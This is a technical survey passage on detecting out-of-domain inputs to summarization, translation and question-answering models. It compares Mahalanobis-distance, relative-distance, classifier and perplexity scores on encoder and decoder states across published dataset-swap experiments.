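An average over a few tokens is noisier than an average over many. A simple model, again an illustration rather than a measurement, gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose that in each direction the true averages of different texts have a variance of 0.1, and that the tokens within a text vary around its true average with a variance of 1. If the tokens are independent, the average over $T$ of them has a total variance of

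$$0.1 + \frac{1}{T}.$$

The variance is 0.14 for 25-token outputs and 0.35 for 4-token outputs. Under a Gaussian fitted to 25-token outputs, ordinary 4-token outputs therefore have an average MD 2.5 times that of 25-token outputs. In 512 dimensions, their average MD would be 1,280 instead of 512, which is far above any sensible threshold, even though only their length is unusual.

In summarization, short length mainly affects the output score, since halving an article from 400 tokens to 200 raises the variance by only about 2 percent. In sentence-by-sentence translation, it affects both scores because the source and the output are both short. It affects the output score most when a model such as T5 answers a question with just a name or a date.

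Subtracting a background reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. If the background has the same center but a variance of 0.2 at 25 tokens, going from 25 tokens to 4 raises the average RMD by about 230, compared with 768 for MD. Only a background with the same variance as the training domain would cancel the inflation completely.

Averaging also dilutes local errors. If one token in a 25-token summary is off by three standard deviations, the average moves by 3/25, or 0.12, about a third of the average's own standard deviation. A single wrong name can easily go undetected unless it also disturbs the states of later tokens.

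The independence assumption is false, because attention mixes information between tokens. Correlation that all tokens of a text share equally acts as extra variance between texts, which averaging can't reduce. If 0.2 of the variance moved from within texts to between them, the factor of 2.5 would fall to 1.5. Correlation between neighboring tokens can instead raise the factor, which would reach 3.3 if two tokens carried only as much information as one independent token.

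Experiments on text embeddings also show that token count is only a rough guide. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) lengthened texts by joining sentences and found that the embeddings of different texts converged more when the added sentences brought new content than when they added length without changing the meaning. This fits the model if $T$ counts varied content instead of tokens.

Text length can shift the center of the embeddings as well as their spread. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cut the same online comments to different lengths and embedded them with DeBERTa, a pretrained encoder. With the overall mean subtracted, the average cosine similarity between comments was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Independent noise would have kept it near zero at every length. The very short and very long comments instead clustered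 in their own regions, away from the mean, so an unusually long text can also look unfamiliar.

Both effects fit into an identity that Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, uses to analyze distance scores. For a group of texts whose embeddings have mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, the average MD is

$$(\nu-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C).$$

The first term measures how far the group's center is from the training mean, and the second measures how widely the group is spread. A new domain of very uniform texts, such as weather bulletins, could therefore have lower scores than the training domain even though its center is farther away. Saghir found this pattern with hate speech. Scoring messages by their distance from normal messages gave an AUROC of 0.444, worse than chance, although a classifier trained on the same features with labels reached 0.644.

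Saghir also shows that a score can seem to detect a difference in domain when it is detecting a difference in length. One score separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared equal numbers of both within each range of lengths. Another score fell only from 0.890 to 0.828. These experiments used a small decoder-only model and measured how its vectors change from layer to layer, so the figures don't transfer to averaged encoder or decoder states. The length control still applies, so a test that switches to a new dataset should compare texts of similar length, and for the output score, outputs of similar length.

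Researchers still disagree about how much information averaging loses in real models. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) notes that an average discards the spread of the token vectors but finds that it still works well in modern text encoders. However, the weighted averages in AP-OOD raised the AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.69 to 0.97 on the input side and from 0.63 to 0.94 on the output side. An average may be good enough for comparing the meanings of texts but still lose details that reveal a text comes from a new publisher.

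### One Gaussian for many kinds of text

News articles come in many kinds, but MD measures distance from the center of a single Gaussian, so an article can score as familiar even when almost no training articles resemble it. Suppose that half of the training articles lie around −3 in some direction and half around +3, each group with a variance of 1. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 10. A new article at 0, where there are almost no training articles, has an MD of 0, while a typical training article at +3 has an MD of 0.9.

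Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, argue that assuming a single cluster is a real defect in text generation, where no class labels divide the training data. Their evidence is two scatter plots of encoder features from translation models, reduced to the two directions of greatest variation, with in-domain and out-of-domain texts plotted together. They report several clusters and conclude that the assumption is false. The plots support that conclusion for these encoders, but they don't measure how much the assumption harms detection, and they don't cover the decoder.

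The decoder may be less affected, at least for short outputs, though this is a conjecture. In the length model above, token noise adds a variance of 0.04 to a 25-token average but only 0.0025 to a 400-token one. The larger variance could blur the gaps between output clusters, while the smaller one would leave input clusters sharp.

Scores that don't assume a Gaussian offer an indirect test. A nearest-neighbor score measures the distance from a new text to nearby training texts, however many clusters the training texts form. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, Ren and colleagues found that it did better than MD on inputs (0.887 against 0.651) and worse on outputs (0.860 against 0.944). Hofmann and colleagues found that it did worse on inputs (0.543 against 0.690) and better on outputs (0.742 against 0.627). The scores also differ in other ways, such as whether they rescale the vectors first, so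 these results don't show that extra clusters are the main weakness for either inputs or outputs.

### Objections from image classification

A more basic objection is that density is the wrong thing to measure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a text or picture can be improbable under the training distribution without being more probable under any other. A detector needs the ratio of the two probabilities. In one of their examples, familiar values follow a Gaussian centered on 0 and new values one centered on 2, both with a variance of 1. Scoring by density means ranking values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking them from low to high gives 0.92, because familiar values far below 0 no longer count as suspicious.

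This objection applies fully to plain MD, for both inputs and outputs. It applies less to RMD and the binary logits because they use background data. The version of RMD that Li and colleagues criticize is the one for image classifiers, which uses no outside data. A background of web text helps to the extent that the new texts resemble it. When Li and colleagues gave a classifier an extra class for unfamiliar pictures, it worked only for pictures similar to the examples of that class.

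Li and colleagues also show that a network may never learn the features that would reveal a new case. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. MD reached an AUROC of only 0.537, because the training task didn't require the network to learn how dogs differ from cats. This should be less of a problem for a summarizer's input score. The decoder receives the article only through the encoder's states, so those states have to carry names, events and numbers. The decoder's last states serve mainly to choose the next word and may drop whatever doesn't affect that choice. This reasoning, which doesn't come from experiments on summarizers, suggests that the objection is stronger against the output score.

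Even when the useful features exist, a distance may weight them wrongly. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of MD by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most informative directions. But like Ren, Fort and colleagues, they needed the new data to find those directions, and directions that suited one new dataset made detection worse on others.

Adding a small constant to every variance is a common way to keep the calculation stable when some variances are tiny, but it creates a related problem. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that distance scores can then fail when the difference between familiar and new cases lies in the low-variance directions. Suppose the variance in one direction is $10^{-12}$ and the added constant is 0.001. A deviation of ten standard deviations should add 100 to the MD but adds only 0.0000001. The arithmetic is the same for encoder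 and decoder states.

The length of the feature vectors is easier to correct. Müller and Hein found that in some image classifiers, pictures with short vectors had low MDs whether they were familiar or not. Scaling all vectors to the same length improved MD in 41 of 44 models and RMD in 39. Averaging token vectors adds another source of variation in length, because the average is long when the vectors point the same way and short when they don't. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71. Scaling the averages would remove this variation and any warning signal it carries.

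Scaling all vectors to the same length isn't always best either. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) divided each vector by a power of its length, where a power of 0 changes nothing and a power of 1 makes all lengths equal. They found that the best power varied from one image model to another, and that they could often choose a good one from in-domain data alone. An operator trying this on a text generator would have to choose the power separately for the encoder and the decoder.

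## Dataset-swap tests on PEGASUS and a translation model

A dataset-swap test checks whether the two density scores can detect texts from a new domain. The experimenter runs a model on held-out texts from its training source and on texts from other sources, then measures how well each score separates the two groups, so no one needs to rate the outputs. Ren and colleagues ran such tests in 2022 on one summarizer and one translation model, using fourteen out-of-domain datasets in total. Vazhentsev and colleagues ran them in 2023 on BART, mBART and T5.

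### The models and test sets

The summarizer was the large version of PEGASUS, fine-tuned on BBC articles. Two of its five out-of-domain datasets are near shifts. These are CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom, which collects articles from 38 major news publications. The far shifts are SAMSum, which contains chat dialogues, *ForumSum* (Khalman, 2021), which contains conversations from a wide variety of internet forums, and Reddit TIFU, which contains informal stories that Reddit users posted and summarized themselves. The overlap in distinct words with the BBC training articles was 31 percent for CNN/Daily Mail and 29 percent for Newsroom, but only 17 percent for Reddit TIFU and 18 percent for ForumSum.

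Ren and colleagues trained their own translation model on the English-French sentence pairs of WMT15. It scored 39.9 BLEU on a standard news test, a respectable result for a small model. BLEU measures word overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Three of the model's nine test sets come from the WMT translation competitions: newstest2014 (news stories) and two 2015 sets of readers' comments on the news. Five come from OPUS, a public collection of translated texts, and cover law, medicine, the Koran, information technology and subtitles. The ninth, MTNT, consists of noisy Reddit comments. Ren and colleagues did not sort these sets into near and far, because single sentences differ less between sources than whole documents do.

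The model generated an output for each test text, and the software computed the input and output scores from the same run. Each AUROC below compares one out-of-domain dataset with in-domain test texts. "Logits" means the classifier's binary logits.

| Test set | MD, input | MD, output | RMD, input | RMD, output | Logits, input | Logits, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Summarization, near shift* | | | | | | |
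| CNN/DailyMail | 0.651 | 0.944 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| Newsroom | 0.799 | 0.933 | 0.930 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.982 |
| *Summarization, far shift* | | | | | | |
| Reddit TIFU | 0.974 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ForumSum | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| SAMSum | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| *Translation* | | | | | | |
| News 2014 | 0.534 | 0.609 | 0.798 | 0.786 | 0.864 | 0.822 |
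| News comments 2015, development set | 0.671 | 0.733 | 0.866 | 0.858 | 0.904 | 0.860 |
| News comments 2015, test set | 0.670 | 0.739 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.904 | 0.865 |
| Law | 0.511 | 0.482 | 0.389 | 0.355 | 0.485 | 0.507 |
| Medicine | 0.704 | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.813 | 0.783 |
| Koran | 0.737 | 0.838 | 0.957 | 0.939 | 0.963 | 0.942 |
| Information technology | 0.828 | 0.900 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.928 | 0.890 |
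| Subtitles | 0.900 | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.950 | 0.910 |
| MTNT | 0.668 | 0.794 | 0.943 | 0.922 | 0.963 | 0.931 |

In summarization, output RMD outperforms input RMD on the near shifts, by 0.130 on CNN/DailyMail and by 0.032 on Newsroom. Given a random BBC article and a random CNN or Daily Mail article, input RMD ranks the two in the wrong order about 17% of the time, and output RMD about 4%. On the far shifts both score at least 0.993, so any difference between them is very small.

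In translation, input RMD leads on eight of the nine sets, but only by small margins. Its largest lead, 0.034, is on the legal texts, which none of the scores flags. Across the other eight sets, its lead averages 0.009 and is at most 0.021.

Ren and colleagues report no error bars for these figures. Hofmann and colleagues reran both experiments in 2026, repeating each measurement on five splits of the data. Outside the legal texts, the AUROC of RMD in translation had a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.010, about the size of most of the leads in the table. The input and output scores come from the same sentences, so the difference between them may vary less than either score alone. Even so, a lead of 0.01 on one translation model is weak evidence for preferring the input score.

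In translation, detection depends more on a test set's similarity to the training data than on whether the score uses the input or the output. Ren and colleagues measured what share of each test set's word sequences, up to four words long, also occurs in the training data. The Koran, subtitles, information technology and MTNT sets have the lowest shares, and input RMD detects all four with an AUROC above 0.94. On medicine and the three WMT sets, which overlap more with the training data, its AUROC is between 0.80 and 0.87.

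### Output for summarization, input for translation?

Ren and colleagues conclude that output scores do better in summarization and input scores do better in translation. That fairly describes the RMD columns, but not the results for the other two scoring rules.

With plain MD, the output score also beats the input score on eight of the nine translation sets, all but legal text. Its leads range from 0.035 on subtitles to 0.126 on MTNT, whereas input RMD's leads in translation are 0.021 or less outside legal text. Someone who had tested only MD would have recommended the output score for both tasks.

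With binary logits, the input side leads on eight translation sets, again excepting law, by an average of 0.036. It also leads on CNN/DailyMail, the summarization set where output RMD has its biggest advantage, by 0.997 to 0.989. The output side is ahead only on Newsroom, by 0.982 to 0.959. Which side does better therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the task.

The switch occurs because using background text improves the input score more than the output score. On CNN/DailyMail, moving from MD to RMD raises the input AUROC by 0.177 and the output AUROC by 0.014. In translation, excluding law, the average gains are 0.185 for the input and 0.099 for the output. One possible explanation, which Ren and colleagues did not test, is that the encoder's embeddings contain more variation unrelated to the domain, such as an article's topic, and that subtracting the distance to general web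 text removes much of it.

An operator with no background collection can use only plain MD, which worked better on the output side for both tasks in this experiment. With a background collection, either side can give good detection in most cases, and choosing between RMD and the classifier matters at least as much as choosing between encoder and decoder.

The classifier has the highest AUROCs on news articles, but part of its 0.997 on CNN/DailyMail may come from shortcuts. C4, a crawl of the web, contains many news pages, so the background examples include text much like the test set. The Daily Mail articles that Ren and colleagues reprint also contain phrases such as "Scroll down for video", which a classifier could learn to associate with web pages. The shortcut explanation is a guess, but Hofmann and colleagues warn more generally that the background data determine a trained detector's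 boundary, which may not suit later texts.

AUROC also does not measure how far a dataset has shifted. Ren and colleagues plotted the scores of all six summarization datasets together. The RMD scores of the CNN, Daily Mail and Newsroom articles fell between those of the BBC articles and the conversations, matching their similarity to the training data. The logit scores of near and far datasets largely overlapped. A system needs that gradation to accept articles from other news publishers but refuse chat logs, so Ren and colleagues consider RMD the better basis for selective generation.

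### A different background for the translator

The translation results above use ParaCrawl as the background. Detection changed little when Ren and colleagues used sentences from C4 instead. They report that both backgrounds put the datasets in the same order, but this slightly overstates the agreement, because information technology drops from second most detectable to fourth under input RMD with C4.

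The comparison between input and output is more sensitive. With ParaCrawl, output logits beat input logits on one translation set of nine. With C4 sentences they win on six:

| Test set | Logits with C4, input | Logits with C4, output | RMD with C4, input | RMD with C4, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News 2014 | 0.848 | 0.853 | 0.833 | 0.818 |
| News comments 2015, development set | 0.916 | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.901 |
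| News comments 2015, test set | 0.916 | 0.919 | 0.911 | 0.898 |
| Law | 0.285 | 0.294 | 0.269 | 0.259 |
| Medicine | 0.808 | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.845 |
| Koran | 0.944 | 0.964 | 0.954 | 0.953 |
| Information technology | 0.918 | 0.901 | 0.924 | 0.947 |
| Subtitles | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| MTNT | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Excluding law, the new background raised the output logits on every set, by 0.041 on average, and the input logits by only 0.003. Input RMD still leads on seven of the nine sets, but output RMD is far enough ahead on medicine and information technology to erase input RMD's average lead. The change of background therefore favored output scores under both rules. Ren and colleagues do not comment on this. C4 sentences are a reasonable background for a translation model, so the finding that input scores are better for translation depends partly on the choice of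 background.

The amount of background text an operator needs also depends on the rule. Hofmann and colleagues varied the number of background documents for the summarizer's input scores. On Reddit and SAMSum, the logits detected nearly everything with as few as eight documents. They tested RMD only with 1,024 documents or more, because the background covariance matrix has no inverse with fewer.

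### Why the output side might lead in summarization

Ren and colleagues suggest, but do not test, one possible reason why the output score does better than the input score in summarization. A bad summary, such as one that repeats itself or is unrelated to the article, looks very different from the human-written references used to fit the in-domain Gaussian, so the output score changes sharply.

Ren and colleagues have human ratings for 100 summaries from each of four datasets, including the BBC and CNN/DailyMail. To hold quality constant, a researcher could keep only the summaries rated 4 or 5 and measure how well the output score separates the BBC from CNN/DailyMail. If bad summaries cause the output score's advantage over the input score, most of that advantage should disappear. If it stays the same, the decoder's states must reflect something else about the new publisher. The far shifts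 can't show whether quality is the cause, even though their summaries are worse, because the input score already detects those datasets almost perfectly.

Another test would remove the human references. Hofmann and colleagues seem to have done this in their rerun by fitting the output score to generated text. The table shows the output score's average AUROC minus the input score's, so positive numbers mean the output score did better. The summarization rows average the two near shifts, and the translation rows average the seven datasets that both teams used, excluding law.

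| Experiment | MD | RMD | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Ren and colleagues | +0.21 | +0.08 | +0.01 |
| Summarization, Hofmann and colleagues | −0.03 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| Translation, Ren and colleagues, ParaCrawl | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Translation, Hofmann and colleagues, ParaCrawl | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under plain MD, the output side's advantage disappears in both tasks, which fits the suggestion that it came from comparing generated text with human text. Under RMD, however, the advantage in summarization is almost as large as before. On CNN/DailyMail, output RMD reached 0.934 in the rerun and input RMD reached 0.814, a gap of 0.120, compared with the 0.130 that Ren and colleagues found. If the rerun used no human references, a contrast with them can't explain this gap.

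A weaker version of the explanation could still be true: bad summaries may differ from the model's own good summaries of BBC articles, whatever text the Gaussian is fitted to. Only a comparison at equal quality would show whether they do. The two experiments also differ in other ways. Hofmann and colleagues trained their own translator, used 100,000 in-domain texts where Ren and colleagues had used 10,000 for the summarizer, and left out ForumSum, which they report has been retracted. Dropping ForumSum matters little, because every density score that Ren and colleagues tried on it had an AUROC of at least 0.973.

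The rerun also gives error rates at a fixed threshold, which are more useful to an operator than AUROC. Hofmann and colleagues set each threshold so that 95 percent of BBC articles passed. Input RMD then missed 63 percent of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, and output RMD missed 25 percent. The classifier missed 2 percent from the input side and 6 percent from the output side. In translation, input and output RMD each missed about 60 percent of out-of-domain sentences on average. When false alarms have to be rare, a detector with an AUROC near 0.8 misses most of the new material.

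### Perplexity and other baselines

Perplexity was a poor detector in both original experiments. On CNN/DailyMail its AUROC was 0.424, worse than chance, because the summarizer's outputs had lower perplexity on average for these articles than for held-out BBC ones. It did better on Newsroom (0.665) and on the far shifts (0.800 to 0.909), but both density scores outperformed it in every test.

Copying may be part of the reason. For a Daily Mail-style report on a Bayern Munich match, the model copied two sentences from the article almost whole, including the "(right)" from a photo caption. Once a model has started to copy a sentence, each next word is easy to predict, so perplexity is low even though the article comes from a new publisher. Raters gave that summary 4 points out of 5, so its low perplexity was misleading about the article's source but not about the summary's quality.

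In translation, the perplexity AUROCs ranged from 0.343 on information technology to 0.657 on the Koran. A value of 0.343 is still informative, since reversing the score would give 0.657. But to know when to reverse it, an operator would have to know in advance which new domains make the model overconfident and which make it less confident.

The rerun confirms that perplexity fails in summarization, with an AUROC of 0.417 on CNN/DailyMail, but contradicts the earlier finding for translation. Hofmann and colleagues found that perplexity averaged 0.72 in translation, slightly above the 0.71 for both input and output MD. The two studies differ greatly on single datasets, with perplexity reaching 0.913 on subtitles in the rerun, compared with 0.359 in 2022. Hofmann and colleagues argue that perplexity works better in translation than in summarization because a source sentence allows few correct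 translations, while an article allows many good summaries. That may be true, but it can't explain why two English-French translators trained on the same corpus gave opposite results. Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps, while Hofmann and colleagues used 100,000 steps and a different optimizer, and either difference could matter. The evidence that perplexity fails looks solid for this summarizer but is unsettled for translation.

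Hofmann and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model, where perplexity did better than MD, averaging 0.78 against 0.68. Perplexity in that test measured how improbable the input text was under the model. An encoder-decoder has no direct equivalent because it assigns probabilities only to its output.

Averaging perplexity over several outputs improved detection on all five summarization datasets, but not enough to make the method useful on CNN/DailyMail. Ren and colleagues generated each summary five or ten times with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. This raised the AUROC on Reddit from 0.909 to 0.970 with five samples and 0.976 with ten. On CNN/DailyMail, the AUROC reached only 0.496 and 0.497, still no better than chance. The method also takes five or ten times as much computation to generate the summaries.

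The nearest-neighbor score, here the distance to the 1,000th closest training embedding, did better. Ren and colleagues conclude that it is not as good as MD or RMD, which is true in every comparison but one of the ten. On CNN/DailyMail, the input score beats both. The input score is better than the output score on CNN/DailyMail and ForumSum, but worse on Newsroom, Reddit and SAMSum. Ren and colleagues took the settings from work on images and did not tune them for text, so a better version may exist.

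They also tried three models built to judge quality. One checks whether an article supports its summary, and its AUROCs ranged from 0.440 to 0.743. For translations they used COMET, trained on human evaluations, and Prism, which uses the probabilities of a separate translation model covering 39 languages. The AUROCs for both ranged from about 0.44 to 0.72. An input from a new domain can still produce a good output, so these low AUROCs don't show that the models judge quality poorly.

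## Dataset-swap tests on BART, mBART and T5

When Ren and colleagues scored their translation model with plain Mahalanobis distance, the decoder detected new domains better than the encoder on eight of nine test sets. In 2023 Vazhentsev and colleagues made the same comparison on other models, and the encoder did better in every translation test. They also tested question answering, where the outputs are only a few tokens long.

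### Models and shifts

Vazhentsev and colleagues fine-tuned mBART (611 million parameters) to make two translation models, one for English-German on WMT17 data and one for English-Russian on WMT20 data. For summarization, they fine-tuned the base version of BART (139 million parameters) separately on four datasets. One was XSum, the BBC articles that Ren and colleagues also used. The others pair emails with their subject lines (AESLC), critics' opinions of a film with the critics' consensus (Movie Reviews), and arguments with the topic under debate (Debate).

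The question-answering tests used a small T5 (77 million parameters) that others had already trained to answer questions, without further training. "In-domain" therefore has a looser meaning in this task. It refers to whichever question set is treated as familiar, although the model never trained on it.

Some of the unfamiliar inputs came from new domains, as in the PEGASUS tests. Others were in a different language, with French given to the translation models and Russian to T5. Vazhentsev and colleagues also shuffled the tokens of in-domain source texts, which destroys the word order but leaves the vocabulary and length almost unchanged.

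The tests used MD and RDE without background correction. Each figure is the average of five runs, and the standard deviation of the MD figures was 0.01 or less in nearly all cases and never above 0.04.

### Translation

The table gives the AUROC of plain MD for each kind of unfamiliar input.

| New input | English-German, encoder | English-German, decoder | English-Russian, encoder | English-Russian, decoder |
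|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled source | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| French | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Audiobook transcripts | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reddit comments | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The encoder score outperformed the decoder score in all eight settings, by 0.15 on average. When the English-Russian model received French, the decoder score was no better than chance. RDE also worked better on the encoder in all eight settings, and its decoder version averaged 0.52, so it detected almost nothing.

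The English-German model often copied French input instead of translating it. Given the sentence "Son côté humain est ressorti", raconte-t-il (roughly, "His human side came out," he says), it returned the sentence unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, an uncertainty score based on the output's probability was 0.05, while the encoder's MD was 0.97. For an in-domain sentence about Twitch and YouTube Gaming, which the model translated correctly, the scores were 0.03 and 0.47. The probability-based score was almost as low for the French copy as for the correct translation, so it would have made the copy seem almost as safe. Vazhentsev and colleagues do not list a decoder score for the copied sentence, but over the whole French test set, the decoder score ranked a French sentence below an in-domain one about a third of the time.

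The encoder's MD was even higher, at 0.99, for the French phrase "Du chant classique pour adolescents" (classical singing for teenagers). The model translated it as "Klassisches Gesang für Jugendliche", which is right except for one grammatical ending.

Copying also explains why some computationally intensive alternatives failed. On French input to the English-German model, the probability score had an AUROC of 0.33, and seven of the fourteen ensemble scores were below 0.5. The best ensemble score reached 0.86, below the encoder's 0.92.

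The English-Russian results are less favorable to MD. The probability score reached 0.88 on French, against 0.74 for MD on the encoder, and 0.98 on audiobook transcripts, against 0.86. The probability score likely did well on French because a model trained to write Cyrillic has less opportunity to copy French confidently. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the density methods as slightly behind on French and Reddit comments for this model, and say that MD beat every ensemble on the transcripts. Their full results contradict the claim about transcripts, where one ensemble score reached 0.97. RDE on the encoder reached 1.00 there, but an operator would have had to know to choose it over MD.

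The audiobook test may also be easier than it sounds. The examples that Vazhentsev and colleagues reprint, such as "AT ANOTHER TIME HARALD ASKED", are entirely in capitals, and so are most of the translations. A score could therefore detect the audiobook texts by their capitals alone. Converting the transcripts to ordinary capitalization would have shown whether this happened, and would probably have brought the results closer to those for Reddit comments.

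Ren and colleagues suggested that the output score works well in summarization because bad outputs look very different from good ones. In these tests, the English-German model's BLEU score fell from 30.9 on in-domain text to 8.6 on shuffled text and 11.0 on Reddit comments. The encoder score still outperformed the decoder score on both, so bad outputs are not enough to give the decoder score an advantage.

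### Summarization

Each cell below gives the encoder's AUROC followed by the decoder's, again for plain MD.

| Trained on | BBC articles | Emails | Movie reviews | Debate | Shuffled source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC articles | – | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| Emails | 0.96 / 0.96 | – | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.79 |
| Movie reviews | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | – | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
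| Debate | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 1.00 | – | 1.00 / 0.96 |

The encoder does better than the decoder in nine of the sixteen settings, worse in two, and equally well in five. Most of the differences are tiny because both score close to 1.00. None of these swaps resembles the change from the BBC to CNN, where the output score had its big advantage in the PEGASUS tests. The input and output scores were about equal on far shifts in the PEGASUS tests too, so the summarization results of the two studies are compatible.

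MD separated the datasets almost perfectly even though the debate summarizer had only 1,626 training examples, about two for each of the 768 dimensions of a BART-base embedding. A covariance matrix estimated from so few texts should be very inaccurate, but a crude estimate seems to be good enough when the shift is this large.

Text length is a possible confounder. The sources average 166 tokens for emails, 217 for debates, 455 for BBC articles and 973 for movie reviews, so a score that responded only to length could separate many of these pairs. Length can't explain all the results, though, because shuffling keeps it nearly constant, and the encoder still detected shuffled text with an AUROC of 1.00 for all four summarizers.

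The decoder outperformed the encoder most clearly when the BBC-trained summarizer received movie reviews (0.95 against 0.87). When the summarizer trained on movie reviews received BBC articles, both scores were perfect. A plausible explanation is that XSum's 204,000 BBC training articles are on all sorts of subjects, including films, so a Gaussian fitted to them covers a wide region in which a movie review may not stand out. A Gaussian fitted to movie reviews is much narrower.

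The results for RDE, which keeps only the strongest patterns of variation, partly support this explanation. For the BBC summarizer, the decoder's RDE beat the encoder's on all four shifts, by 0.95 to 0.58 on movie reviews. For the other three summarizers, the encoder's RDE led in eleven of twelve settings and tied in the twelfth. The strongest patterns among BBC encoder embeddings may mostly reflect an article's topic, in which case they would reveal little about its source. The study did not examine what the patterns represent, so this is a conjecture. It suggests that XSum, the dataset behind every PEGASUS summarization result, is unusually difficult for encoder scores.

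Probabilities did badly here too. With the movie-review summarizer, the probability score had AUROCs between 0.20 and 0.34 on the other three datasets, while MD detected all three perfectly, whether computed on the input or the output.

### Question answering

The familiar question sets were SimpleQuestions and the English machine translations of the Russian questions in RuBQ 2.0. The new domain was Mintaka, a set of more complex questions.

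| New input | SimpleQuestions, encoder | SimpleQuestions, decoder | RuBQ, encoder | RuBQ, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian questions | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Mintaka | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Shuffled questions | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The encoder scores higher in all six settings, by 0.22 on average, the widest margin of the three tasks. With RDE, the decoder scores higher in one setting, Russian questions with RuBQ as the familiar set (0.97 against 0.88).

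T5's answers to unfamiliar questions were often gibberish. Asked in English for the capital of Romania, it answered "Bucharest", with an encoder MD of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asked the same question in Russian, it produced meaningless fragments of Cyrillic, and the encoder MD rose to 0.94. The uncertainty based on output probability should also have risen, but it fell from 0.10 to 0.03. The same problem appeared across the whole test. One ensemble score had an AUROC of 0.02 on Russian questions, meaning that it almost always indicated more confidence on them than on the English ones.

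### Other ways to pool the vectors

Vazhentsev and colleagues tried the alternatives to the last-layer average on both the encoder and the decoder, in seven settings. Each cell again lists the encoder figure first, then the decoder figure. The decoder figure for English-Russian audiobooks is 0.77 here and 0.75 in their main results.

| Pooling | En-De, audiobooks | En-De, Reddit | En-Ru, audiobooks | En-Ru, Reddit | RuBQ, Russian | RuBQ, Mintaka | RuBQ, shuffled |
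|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, last layer | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.72 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.95 / 0.65 |
| Maximum, last layer | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.63 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.62 |
| Average, all layers | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.57 | 1.00 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.62 |
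| Maximum, all layers | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.54 / 0.59 | 0.13 / 0.45 | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.97 / 0.18 | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.87 / 0.55 |

The encoder would still outperform the decoder in all seven settings if each used its best pooling method for that setting, so a poor choice of pooling method for the decoder does not explain the encoder's lead.

A poor choice of setting could hide the encoder's lead, however. With the maximum over the last layer, the decoder beats the encoder on English-Russian audiobooks, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.63. The maximum also improves the decoder on English-German audiobooks, but it reduces the decoder's AUROC on English-Russian Reddit comments from 0.60 to 0.38. Tuning the decoder on audiobooks would therefore have selected a setting that ranks Reddit comments worse than chance.

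### Why the translation results conflict

Reddit comments are the closest match between the two studies. On the noisy comments in MTNT, Ren and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.668 for the input and 0.794 for the output. The two mBART models reached 0.72 and 0.75 with the encoder, and 0.60 and 0.65 with the decoder. The encoder figures are fairly similar, but the decoder figures differ by at least 0.14. The comparison is rough because the comments, languages and models all differ, but it suggests that most of the disagreement is in the decoder results.

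The lack of a background correction in the mBART tests can't explain the conflict, because both sets of results use plain MD. In the PEGASUS study's translation tests, the correction helped the input score more than the output score, so adding it to the mBART tests would probably have widened the encoder's lead.

The choice of shifts explains part of the conflict. Shuffled words and a foreign language are visible in the source, but a translator may turn some of it into fairly ordinary output. The encoder's average lead is 0.21 on shuffled and French text but only 0.10 on audiobooks and Reddit comments. So easy-to-see shifts increase the lead, but the encoder still leads without them. A foreign language also doesn't guarantee a high encoder score. Darrin and colleagues gave German and Spanish text to a translation model for French and present the result as a failure case for MD on encoder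 features.

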